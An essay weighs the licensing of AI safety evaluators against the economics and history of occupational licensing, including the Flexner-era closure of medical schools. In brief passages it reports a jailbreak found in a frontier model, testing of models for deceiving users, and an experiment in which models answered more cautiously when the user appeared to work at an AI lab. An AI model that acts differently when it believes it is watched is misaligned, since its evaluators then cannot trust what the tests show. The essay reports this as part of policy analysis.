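# Licensing AI Safety Evaluators: What the History of Professional Credentials Predicts

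## What it would mean to license the people who test AI models

A frontier-model safety evaluation tests whether one of the most capable general-purpose AI models could help someone do serious harm, and whether its safeguards work. The companies that build these models run such tests themselves and also hire outsiders to do so. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers began to ask who should be allowed to do this work. Under several laws and bills, a government would list or approve the testers, and starting in 2029, California will bar unregistered AI auditors from some audits.

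Medicine, law and accounting have had licensing requirements for generations. Defenders of these requirements usually presented them as a way to keep out incompetent practitioners, but they often kept out competitors as well. How far that record applies to AI depends partly on what the testers do.

An evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. An AI auditor checks, on someone else's behalf, whether a developer's systems and controls meet a stated standard or law. One organisation can do both. As an evaluator, it might test whether a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, and as an auditor, it might check whether the developer ran the pathogen tests it had promised.

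### An evaluation from commission to report

Suppose a developer has a new model nearly ready for release. Its staff have tested how much the model helps with biological weapons, and the score falls just below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards. The example is based on practices that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes among its members.

The developer picks the evaluator, agrees on the scope and dates, and signs the contract. A score close to the threshold is a good reason to bring in outside evaluators, since a small error in the test could change the decision.

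The evaluator then needs access to the exact prompts, the rules for scoring the answers, and a version of the model nearly identical to the one the developer tested. Even the Forum, which represents the companies that would have to supply all this, concedes that such access is often difficult to arrange. Documents alone may not be enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies and who thinks that auditors mainly need to talk to the staff and that a million documents are as useless as none.

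Suppose the evaluator sends a biologist, an engineer who understands such models, and someone good at statistics. They start by rerunning the developer's test. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the score, and so can the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Because the answers also vary from run to run, the team looks for a result that holds across many runs. The biologist asks whether the test measures the right thing. A model may do well on a quiz about pathogens because its training covered microbiology, but helping to build a weapon takes more than that.

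After checking the developer's work, the team writes new tasks of its own and attacks the safeguards with the tricks a malicious user would try. Who the tester appears to be can also affect how a model answers. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

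The report goes to the people at the company who decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. The contract determines whether anyone else can read it, unless a law requires disclosure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves any right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety.

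In this sequence, only the developer judges whether the evaluator is competent, and it does so when it signs the contract. A credential would move some or all of that judgement to someone else.

### Who tests models now

Developers' own teams carry out the basic risk assessments, and outsiders supplement them. In the United States the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and other leading developers joined them in 2026. All of this is voluntary. CAISI's budget is $15 million, but Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, thinks it needs $100 million a year or more.

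Private organisations do much of the rest of the testing. METR, a non-profit, studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive their users. Commercial security firms charge clients to attack their models' safeguards. Academics such as Chiodo audit companies alongside their university work. Other people and firms test models without being commissioned. In June 2026, for example, another company found a jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's model Fable 5 and alerted administration officials. The government responded with an export control directive that in effect suspended the model worldwide. Sexton notes that the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation.

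The episode shows why it is hard to define a licence's scope of practice, the list of tasks that only licence holders may perform. If the scope covered every attempt to break a model's safeguards, the company that found the jailbreak would have needed a licence first. Outsiders could keep looking for flaws without one if the scope covered only the formal reports that developers commission.

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out formal assessments that are both rigorous and secure, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Chiodo goes further, arguing that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot check a job that none of them knows how to do.

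### The ladder of credentials

Governments and trade bodies can vouch for a worker in several ways, which differ mostly in what happens to people who lack the credential. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) ranks licensing as the strictest, above certification and registration. *The Inverted Pyramid* (Ross 2017) gives everyday American examples. These are more useful than its conclusions, because Ross wrote for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing.

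- *Registration* is a duty to enter one's name on a public list, usually with no test of competence. Kansas requires it of roofers. The list helps the state find a roofer who takes a deposit and disappears, but it says nothing about whether the roofer can fix a roof.
- *Certification* gives a title to those who meet a standard, and others may still do the work without the title. Around 270,000 of an estimated 740,000 American car mechanics held the main private certificate in 2017. In most states the others could repair cars just as legally. A state can also protect a title by law, as California does with "certified interior designer".
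- *Licensing* is a legal ban on doing the work without permission, which goes only to those who meet the entry criteria. Funeral directors needed a licence in every American state but Colorado when Ross wrote.
- *Accreditation* is formal recognition that an organisation is competent for a stated task. The motoring club AAA accredits repair shops, for instance, and other bodies accredit the programmes that certify individuals.

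Accreditation differs somewhat from the other three because its force depends on who requires it, so a credential's name is a poor guide to how many people it excludes. A driver can ignore AAA's list, but a law that accepted reports only from accredited organisations would make accreditation close to a licence. Private buyers can have the same effect. The OECD gives the example of insurers who reimburse a service only when a licensed specialist provides it.

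Credentials can also become stricter over time. Ross recounts that American interior designers mostly failed to persuade legislators to license them, so their professional society backed milder laws that set up state boards. Designers tied to the society dominated the boards, and the industry then lobbied for tighter rules, often successfully. One example can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a register of AI auditors deserves attention even if joining it costs almost nothing.

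### Four things a government can license

People who argue about "AI licensing" are often talking about licensing different things. In medicine, these are fairly separate: one authority approves drugs, another licenses hospitals, a third accredits the laboratories that run blood tests, and a fourth licenses doctors. The AI equivalents are the model, the developer, the evaluating organisation and the individual evaluator, respectively.

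A licence for a model is permission to release it. The Center for American Progress uses the word in this sense in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which criticises the export controls that forced two Anthropic models out of public use in June 2026. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could choose to give the federal government up to 30 days with a frontier model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order created no mandatory licence. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework containing the terms (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). President Trump had by then named the national intelligence director to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*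 (2026).

A developer's licence would apply to the company and cover how it governs itself. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, former White House staffer Dean Ball argues that regulation should focus on companies rather than individual models. Developers produce many models, and a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in a year, so any threshold based on a model's size soon becomes outdated. Companies also use powerful models internally before the public sees them. Future models may change weekly or even hourly, which would make it unclear what a regulator had approved.

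Ball would have private organisations check AI models and the government license those organisations. A federal agency or an appointed council would review applications and could approve one organisation for cyber risks and another for biological ones. Such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO), meaning an AI auditor that a state has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Federal bills would create a similar role nationally.

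Medicine and law license individuals, who keep their licences when they change employers. Whether a regulator licenses organisations or individuals affects who is excluded. An approved organisation can hire a skilled tester who has no degree and take responsibility for the results, but a personal licence that required a degree would exclude that tester everywhere. A rule that recognised only organisations would exclude researchers who work alone.

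### How a credential for testers filters developers

A credential for AI evaluators would apply to a small trade, but it may affect the companies they test more than the evaluators themselves, because a developer that needs a recognised evaluator's report depends on whoever decides which evaluators to recognise.

A statute could require developers to be certified, or incentives could make certification necessary in practice. Hyperdimensional lists several such incentives: a government might buy only from certified developers or give them some protection from lawsuits, large corporations might refuse to use an uncertified company's models, and insurers might refuse to cover that company. Operating without a certificate could then be legal but financially unworkable.

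As a hypothetical example of how the filter would work, suppose two approved evaluators can test for biological risks, each handles one model at a time, and a test takes six weeks. Five developers finish models in the same week. Two get their reports after six weeks, two more after twelve, and the last after eighteen. Ball observes that developers recover a significant share of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up, so a wait like that could be ruinous. A company with a standing contract would probably be tested before a newcomer.

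If the approving body approves evaluators freely and there are twenty of them, all short of business, the most lenient has an advantage, because developers choose and pay their evaluators. The certificate may then filter out nobody. Sexton raises this danger in warning that IVOs could become rubber stamps for the industry.

An evaluator's finding can also affect a developer through government action. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, an IVO that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone, IVO or government, to decide before release whether to block a model. Government intervention would depend on an evaluator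 reporting the risk, so it matters who the evaluators are and who pays them.

### What a credentialing body has to get right

Any body that grants credentials has three jobs: setting entry criteria that predict good work, finding and removing bad practitioners, and resisting capture, which means coming to serve the people it regulates, or those who pay them, instead of the public. We can judge a profession's record by how well its credentialing body does the first two jobs and by whose interests its rules protect.

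Entry criteria go wrong through credentialism, which means requiring qualifications that do not predict how well someone does the work. This often excludes capable people who lack those qualifications. The OECD observes that regulators typically try to ensure quality through inputs such as training requirements, and that there is little good evidence that quality improves as a result. The problem is worse in AI evaluation because there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so a board writing an entry exam would have little basis for checking whether scores predict later performance. The board might be tempted to require degrees and years of experience because they are easy to count.

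Policing competence is difficult for a different reason. A report that found no dangerous capability reads much the same whether the model lacked the capability or the tester failed to bring it out, and the client may never learn which. Complaints and disciplinary totals are therefore weak evidence of competence. By Ross's account, California's interior design council permanently revoked only six certificates between 1999 and 2017, which is equally consistent with careful designers and with a council that seldom investigated them.

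Either evaluators or developers could capture the licensing scheme. Established evaluators might press for criteria that they already meet and newcomers do not. That would be rent-seeking, the use of rules to raise one's own income without producing more value. Developers might press for lenient evaluators, or for rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signalled support for something like Ball's scheme. Their support means that the companies under inspection will have a large say in its design. It does not show that the scheme would favour them, since they may only want predictable rules after that month's export controls.

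The OECD's standard advice is to separate the body that regulates a profession from the one that represents it. That is harder in AI evaluation, where so few people understand the work that overlapping ties are hard to avoid. Ball, for example, discloses an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, and a forthcoming job at OpenAI. A board that excluded everyone with ties to evaluators or developers might have no members who could judge an evaluation's quality.

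## Why licensing can help, and what economists have measured

Customers struggle to judge the work of evaluators, as they do with some other sellers. Economists have analysed such markets since 1970, when George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about bad used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they do not sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more owners decide not to sell.

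Hayne Leland applied the argument to the professions in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). If a government bars the worst practitioners, average quality rises, buyers offer more, and the higher pay attracts good practitioners who had stayed away. Licensing can therefore increase the total number of practitioners, even though it excludes some.

### A market that needs a minimum standard

Suppose the quality of sellers, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A seller of quality q could earn q elsewhere, and a buyer values the job at 1.5q, so every sale would create a gain of 0.5q. But buyers know only the average quality of the sellers who are working, so they pay 1.5 times that average.

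With no standard, this market collapses. At a price of 1, only sellers with a quality of 1 or less will work. Their average quality is 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, sellers with a quality above 0.75 leave, and buyers value the average quality of the rest at only 0.56. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p, so the price keeps falling until nobody trades.

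Now suppose a government bans everyone with a quality below some minimum L. The working sellers have qualities between L and the price p, and their average is worth 0.75(L + p) to buyers. The price settles where it equals that value, at p = 3L. With a minimum of 0.5, the price is 1.5 and half of all sellers work. Sellers above 1.5 are allowed to work but find the price too low. With a minimum of two-thirds, the price reaches 2, which is enough to attract even the best. Raising the minimum further only excludes more sellers, while the price keeps rising, to 1.5 + 0.75L, because the average quality improves.

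| Minimum quality | Price | Share of all sellers who work | Gain per working seller | Total gain per potential seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 0% | None | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 2.00 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 2.625 | 25% | 0.875 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the average gain across everyone who might have worked, including the people the bar keeps out. This average is highest when the bar is two-thirds.

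This example assumes that each practitioner's quality is fixed, but real practitioners can improve through training. Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) treats a licence as a compulsory investment in training, and training makes good work cheaper to produce. Customers who care a lot about quality gain from licensing, while those who would have been content with a cheap, basic service pay for training they don't value.

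### Why practitioners set the bar too high

A seller who is sure to clear a higher bar would prefer one. Suppose a seller has quality 1.5 and gives up 1.5 by doing the job. With the bar at two-thirds, the price is 2 and this seller nets 0.50. With the bar at 1.5, the price is 2.625 and the seller nets 1.125. The higher bar more than doubles this seller's net earnings but halves the market's total gain. The sellers between two-thirds and 1.5 bear that loss, and a board made up of people who passed does not include them. Such a board can set the bar too high in good faith, because its members see quality and incomes rise with every increase and rarely meet the people they turned away.

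In the example, buyers break even wherever the bar is set, because they pay exactly what average quality is worth to them. In most real markets, scarcity also raises prices, so buyers lose too.

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing almost inevitably becomes a tool of the trade it covers, and that certification would inform buyers without banning anyone. The example partly supports Friedman. A certificate requiring a quality of two-thirds would produce the same gain as a licence, since buyers would hire the certificate holders and the market for everyone else would collapse anyway. The results differ when the standard is too high. If the only certificate required a quality of 1.5, a rival body could offer another to sellers between 0.5 and 1.5, whose work would be illegal under a licence with the same requirement. These sellers would find work at a price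 of 1.5, and the total gain would rise from 0.22 to 0.47.

The case for a ban therefore needs more than ignorant buyers, and the strongest candidate is harm to third parties. In her review of the evidence, *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026), Janna Johnson gives the example of plumbers, whose badly installed fittings can contaminate a public water system. Suppose that in the worked example each job by a seller of quality below 1 also did 0.6 of damage to strangers. Buyer and seller together gain less than 0.5 from such a job, so society would be better off without it, and the best bar rises from two-thirds to 1. Better information would not solve this problem, because a buyer who could see quality perfectly would still hire the careless seller when somebody else bears the damage. AI evaluation for biological risks looks more like plumbing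 than hairdressing in this respect, since a missed danger would mostly hurt people other than the developer and the evaluator.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that legislatures pass licensing rules and other regulations because industries seek them as protection from competition. Larkin (2017) restates the argument in *A Public Choice Analysis of Occupational Licensing*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Larkin reasons that if licensing mainly protected customers, they would be the ones asking for it, but most requests come from practitioners.

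That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Without a bar, the good sellers in the example have no work, so they have good reason to campaign for the bar that is best for everyone, and then for a higher one. The economist Timothy Taylor, on the blog Conversable Economist, describes the resulting alliance with an old label, "Baptists and bootleggers". Both groups supported legal limits on alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the limits made their business more profitable. A licensing bill can likewise attract both people who fear harm and people who fear competition.

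### How American states came to license so many jobs

History has many examples of both motives. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) traces the laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Occupations covered by licensing laws accounted for about 6% of American employment in 1950 and about 23% in 2020. If states had passed no new laws after 1950, growth in the jobs that already required a licence would have raised the share to only about 12%.

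Carollo and colleagues tested whether states license occupations out of concern for the public. They scored each occupation's tasks on measures including how much damage an error could do and how hard the work is to learn. States were more likely to license high-scoring occupations and tended to license them earlier, but over time licensing spread to less risky and less complex jobs.

Carollo and colleagues test for self-interest using European immigration in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A simple comparison would be misleading, because immigrants may have gone to places where a trade was booming for other reasons. But new arrivals tended to settle where earlier migrants from the same country lived, and different nationalities tended to work in different trades. The researchers used these patterns to predict which trades in which states would face new competitors. States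 were more likely to regulate the trades that faced more of this competition. Stigler would have expected this result, but it doesn't rule out a public motive, because a sudden influx of newcomers might also have made customers worry about quality.

Carollo and colleagues also recorded when each state's professional associations began for nine large occupations, including dentists, architects and estate agents. The chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the association's founding. Some of that rise may have occurred because practitioners who already wanted regulation founded associations to pursue it. Founding a national association had no detectable direct effect.

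Two other patterns in the data are relevant to new registers such as California's for AI auditors. States eventually replaced more than half of their registration and certification laws with licensing, the change the interior designers had hoped for. They permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the laws in the data, and many of those repeals came after the job had almost vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. Laws also spread from state to state, and roughly a quarter of the occupations were first regulated in California, New York or Texas.

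Carollo and colleagues explain the drift towards strictness with a model in which a politician weighs the public's welfare against support from a professional association. The association wants the standard raised until a further increase would cost its members more in training than it adds to their pay. The best standard for the public depends on training costs for everyone in the trade. The standard therefore ends up too high if meeting it costs members less than the average worker, and too low if it costs them more. Carollo and colleagues expect standards that are too high to be more common, partly because members are likely to be more able than average, and partly because most licensing laws spare existing practitioners some of the cost.

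### Grandfathering

Grandfathering exempts people already in a trade from new entry requirements. Some statutes give every existing practitioner a licence automatically. Others accept years of experience in place of the new training, or let people keep practising if they pass the exam.

Grandfathering removes the main reason an existing practitioner might have to oppose a high bar. In the worked example, a seller of quality 1 earns 1.25 when the bar is 1. A bar of 1.5 would put that seller out of work. With an exemption, the seller could charge about 2.6 and earn about 1.6, as long as exempt sellers were too few to lower average quality. The whole burden then falls on people who have not yet entered the trade, many of whom don't yet know they will want to.

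There is still a practical case for exemptions. A government that enforced a new standard on everyone at once might lose competent people who lacked the right paperwork, and a small trade might have few others to do the work. But exemptions also let any weak practitioners who receive them keep working, sometimes for decades, under the same title as those who met the standard.

### Wages and entry

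To study the effects of licensing, economists compare people doing the same job under different licensing rules. Simply comparing the pay of licensed and unlicensed workers shows little about those effects. Licensed workers tend to have more education, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020) points out, and would probably earn more even without a licence.

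*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) measures the effects of licensing across the American economy. States license different occupations. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. Using a national survey that has asked about licences since 2015, Kleiner and Soltas compared pay, hours and the number of workers in each combination of state and occupation, after adjusting for differences between states and between occupations. They found that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut employment by 29%.

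They then used a model to estimate who gains and who loses. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore roughly 70% of that loss, because a licence required an average of about 1.4 years of training and their higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost of that training. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, enough to offset about 80% of the rise in prices.

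Kleiner and Soltas's estimate of the loss to customers is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they compared only similar occupations within a state, the estimated fall in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also left out harm to third parties, for lack of evidence. Their verdict would reverse only if licensing benefited third parties by about as much as customers will pay for the training. They find that implausible for the jobs they studied, but it would be less implausible for work where one mistake can hurt thousands of people.

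They also found that employment fell by about half among the quarter of workers whose backgrounds predicted the most frequent changes of occupation, and barely changed among the half least likely to switch. Long training makes little sense for someone who expects to do a job for only two or three years. A strict licence could similarly reduce the number of AI evaluators if the field relies on people who come from biology, security or academic research for a few years.

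Other researchers agree that licensing raises wages but mostly report smaller effects. Dodini compared the same occupations on either side of state borders and found that licensing raised earnings by about 8%, according to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*. Workers also earned less where more of the people with similar skills were in licensed jobs, perhaps because people shut out by licensing had crowded into the remaining jobs. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, found that licensed workers in 44 countries earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Johnson cites a study by Carollo that used differences in when states passed their laws and found that wages were about 4% higher 25 years after licensing began.

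The evidence on entry is much less settled. Carollo found a modest increase in employment after licensing. *The New Closed Shop?* (2017), by the sociologist Beth Redbird, used 30 years of licensing data on about 300 occupations and found that licensing did not raise wages and that it increased entry, especially among historically disadvantaged groups. Redbird argues that a trade without formal rules still has gatekeepers, who may rely on family ties or personal contacts, and that a published list of requirements gives outsiders a way in. The wage result conflicts with most other research, but the entry result is consistent with Carollo's. Both researchers had data on how the laws changed over time, and neither found the large drop that Kleiner and Soltas inferred from differences between states.

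Economic theory allows for either result. Johnson explains that training costs deter entrants, but buyers pay more if they believe quality has improved, and higher pay attracts entrants. A licence that raised quality enough could attract so many entrants that wages fell back to their original level.

### Licences as signals

A licence can also help people whom employers would otherwise misjudge. Many licensing laws bar people with serious criminal convictions, so a licence is evidence of a clean record. Blair and Chung, in a 2025 study that Johnson describes, looked at states that forbid employers to ask applicants about convictions. An employer who can't ask may assume that a Black man has a conviction. Blair and Chung found that licensing substantially narrowed the wage gap between Black and white men in those states. Other researchers have found smaller gaps between minority and white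 workers among licensed nurses and dental assistants.

These gains go to people who obtain the licence. The Institute for Justice's *Licensing’s Negative Effects* cites research in which licensing reduced the number of Black men in an occupation by up to 19% and the number of Black women by up to 22%. It also reports that immigrants are 30% to 35% less likely than other workers to hold a licence. The institute chose evidence that suits its campaign, but its figures don't contradict Blair and Chung's, because a credential can raise the pay of outsiders who get in while reducing how many do. An evaluator without a well-known employer or university might gain in the same way from a credential that anyone could earn by passing a test.

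### Prices and quality

If higher prices bought better work, customers might be getting a fair deal. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied this on a large website where homeowners hire painters, electricians and other professionals. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to a trade-press account, JLC's *Research*. In a 2019 draft, they explained how they separated the effect of a licence from the skill of its holder. The website began displaying professionals' licences at different times, so they could see whether customers responded when a licence appeared.

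The draft concluded that customers placed no value on the licence. The published version is milder. It found that customers responded more to reviews than to licences, with some sign that they treated the two as substitutes. States with stricter requirements had less competition and higher prices, and their customers were no more satisfied. The result applies to work that a customer can inspect. A homeowner can tell whether a wall has an even coat of paint, but an electrician's five-star rating is little evidence of the quality of the wiring behind it. An AI developer choosing an evaluator also doesn't have thousands of earlier customers' reviews to consult.

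Studies of other occupations mostly find no clear improvement either. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies of licensing and quality. By the institute's classification, five found that licensing improved quality, twelve found no effect, nine had mixed results and three found that quality got worse. Three of the five positive studies concern estate agents and rely on complaints or disciplinary actions, which are weak evidence of competence. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) found that customers did not generally give higher ratings where licensing applied, and in some cases gave lower ones.

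Licensing may still improve quality in some occupations. Johnson points out that most of these studies can only cover jobs that some states license and others don't. That excludes modern doctors and lawyers and leaves mainly occupations where the case for licensing was weak to begin with. Kleiner and Soltas tried to address this by extrapolating from their data, and estimated that licensing has no effect on customers' willingness to pay in jobs that no state licenses, but raises it by about 50% in jobs that every state licenses, enough to make licensing worthwhile there. These estimates extend the trend a long way. Willingness to pay also depends on what customers believe, so they may pay extra for a licence even if it hasn't improved quality.

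Quality is hard to measure. Researchers have used proxies such as Uber drivers' ratings, the selectivity of teachers' colleges and, in a study of the rule requiring accountants to complete 150 hours of college credit, the speed of promotion. None of these would detect a rare disaster. Johnson notes that a flaw in a bridge may stay hidden for decades.

Some licensing requirements have little to do with skill. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, observes that a worker's ability to pay a licensing fee is a poorer guide to competence than education or experience. Other studies compare strict rules with stricter ones. If 1,500 hours of compulsory training produce no better work than 1,000, the first 1,000 may still have been useful. Grandfathering, which exempts existing practitioners from a new standard, also makes a law's effect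 harder to measure. In the law's early years most practitioners may never have met the standard, so a researcher who compares quality just before and just after the law takes effect is largely comparing the same people.

The clearest positive result comes from midwifery, where these obstacles were unusually small. States began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and officials kept good records of deaths in childbirth. Those deaths fell by around 8% where the laws took effect.

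## Medicine: school closures, state boards and patient safety

The midwifery laws were part of a larger effort to regulate American medicine. When that effort began in the 1870s, almost anyone could treat patients for money. By the late 1920s, a new doctor generally had to earn a four-year medical degree and pass a state exam, and often had to complete two years of college first. The change shut many people out of medicine, but it also provides some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives.

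### How a school's rating became a condition of a licence

Illinois's Medical Practice Act of 1877, which many other states copied, required anyone practising medicine to have a licence from a new State Board of Health. The board accepted a diploma from any medical school it recognised, and could examine people who didn't have one. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites the board's own estimate that the act drove at least 1,400 "non-graduates" out of the state within a year.

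West Virginia passed a stricter law in the early 1880s. The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr* describes it as the first genuinely restrictive medical licensing law any state put into effect. The law exempted doctors who had practised in the state for ten years. Frank Dent had practised for only about five years. He held a diploma from a Cincinnati college that taught "eclectic" medicine, which relied heavily on herbal remedies. The state board rejected the diploma because it did not consider the college reputable. Dent took the case to the US Supreme Court, which upheld the law in 1889.

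A state board could now end a doctor's career by judging their school inadequate, but its few part-time doctors had no practical way to inspect schools across the country. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national society of doctors, took on that work. It set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, and in 1906 the council began inspecting all 160 or so medical schools. According to the sociologist Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the council rated 82 as acceptable, 46 as imperfect but redeemable and 32 as beyond saving.

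The council kept this list private, since professional etiquette discouraged doctors from criticising one another in public. It turned to the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, whose trustees authorised an outside study in November 1908. The foundation gave the job to Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical training. *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (Flexner, 1910) described every school by name, many of them scathingly.

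A bad rating could then close a school. For most of the period from 1900 to 1940, nearly every state board had the power to refuse graduates of "inferior" schools, according to data from Anderson and colleagues. When a board adopted the rating as its own, a badly rated school's diploma no longer led to a licence in that state, so students had little reason to enrol. A school that depended on student fees had to improve, merge or close. No legislature needed to vote on any particular school, so in effect a private society of doctors came to decide which schools could train its members' future competitors.

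### What the Flexner report changed

*The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (Schmick, 2022) reports that the number of American medical schools fell by 40% between 1905 and 1915. Flexner's 1910 report recommended closing all but 28 of them, but the dates don't support attributing the whole decline to it. Starr counts 162 schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 95 in 1915, a loss of almost eight a year before the report and about seven a year after it.

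Much of the pressure on medical schools came from the expense of longer courses and laboratories, and from tougher entry requirements, which reduced the number of students paying fees. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) compared states that adopted seven medical licensing requirements at different times between 1870 and 1930. Two of them, a four-year medical degree and two years of college before it, clearly reduced the number of doctors per head. The earliest laws, which only required a licence or set up a board, did not.

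Flexner's report probably still mattered. The weakest schools had presumably closed first, so keeping up the same pace of closures after 1910 may have taken more pressure. Flexner also made public the kind of judgement the AMA had kept to itself, and later helped direct Rockefeller money to a small group of favoured schools. But many of the schools that closed in the following decade would probably have closed without the report.

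### Who lost a way in

The same question of timing applies to the Black medical schools. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) lists 13 that closed, counting one school twice because it moved from Jackson to Memphis. Seven had closed by 1908, most after only a few years and with few or no graduates. Flexner found seven Black schools still open and recommended keeping two, Howard and Meharry. The other five closed between 1910 and 1923.

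Those five schools already had little money, and segregation limited both their students' earlier schooling and their access to hospitals. Enrolment at Black medical schools had begun to fall by 1906, when the Association of American Medical Colleges was requiring entrants to have a four-year high school diploma. The requirement looked neutral but excluded many Black applicants, because few Black children could attend a high school that offered that diploma. Flexner's interest in Black people's health was partly about protecting white people from infection. In the report, he warned that Black people passed hookworm and tuberculosis to their white neighbours, and concluded that "the negro must be educated not only for his sake but for ours" (quoted in Washington University School of Medicine's *1910*).

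Campbell and colleagues estimated how many doctors the five schools might have trained by 2019. They assumed that each school would have grown as Howard and Meharry did, or as fast as Morehouse, a Black medical school that produced its first four-year graduates in the 1980s, up to a limit of 100 graduates a year. The slower growth rate gives about 27,800 extra graduates and the faster one about 35,300. If only the two schools still open in 1912 had survived, the range would fall to between 10,600 and 13,400. If all five had survived, they would have added 355 Black graduates in 2019 alone, an increase of 29%.

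These figures depend heavily on the assumed growth. The five schools together had averaged about 30 graduates a year, and without growth they would have trained roughly 3,000 doctors by 2019. Their growth would have depended on donors, who mostly preferred the schools that Flexner praised. Even 3,000 is a large number for a group with so few other ways into medicine. Black men made up 2.7% of American doctors in 1940 and 2.6% in 2018, according to *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024).

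Women lost ground too, as their share of the profession fell after 1900. Their number had grown from about 2,000 in 1880 to roughly 7,000 in 1900, according to the book chapter *Women and the Profession*. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) reports that by then they were more than a tenth of practising doctors in some cities. Historians often link the fall to the school closures, and several women's medical colleges did close. Women also faced barriers that had nothing to do with ratings, since mixed schools could turn them away and most hospitals would not take them as interns. Flexner wrote that if the women's colleges closed, hospitals would have to offer women internships on the same terms as men, but no licensing board had the power to make them do so.

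### What patients gained

Law and Kim tested whether stricter licensing saved lives. They scored each state from 0 to 7 by the number of requirements it had adopted, and compared the scores with death rates in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, controlling for income, urban growth and fixed differences between states. They expected an effect only where a better doctor could have made a difference. Infant deaths, deaths in childbirth and deaths from appendicitis were lower where licensing was stricter. Cancer deaths were not lower, which fits the theory because even the best doctors could do little about cancer at the time. The total death rate did not change detectably. Deaths from diabetes did not either, which counts somewhat against the theory because doctors had insulin from 1922.

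Law and Kim also found no sign that stricter licensing raised doctors' incomes, contrary to a 1945 study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets. But it did increase the number of malpractice cases that reached appeal courts. Law and Kim suggest that licensing set a clearer standard of care, which patients could use against doctors in court.

Anderson and colleagues' evidence is thinner than this range of results suggests. They point out that the figures for deaths in childbirth covered only two years, 1920 and 1930. A state that tightened its medical licensing in that decade may also have improved its hospitals or public health services. An earlier study by Paul (1984), which appears in the Institute for Justice's list of research on quality, found that licensing doctors had no effect on death rates.

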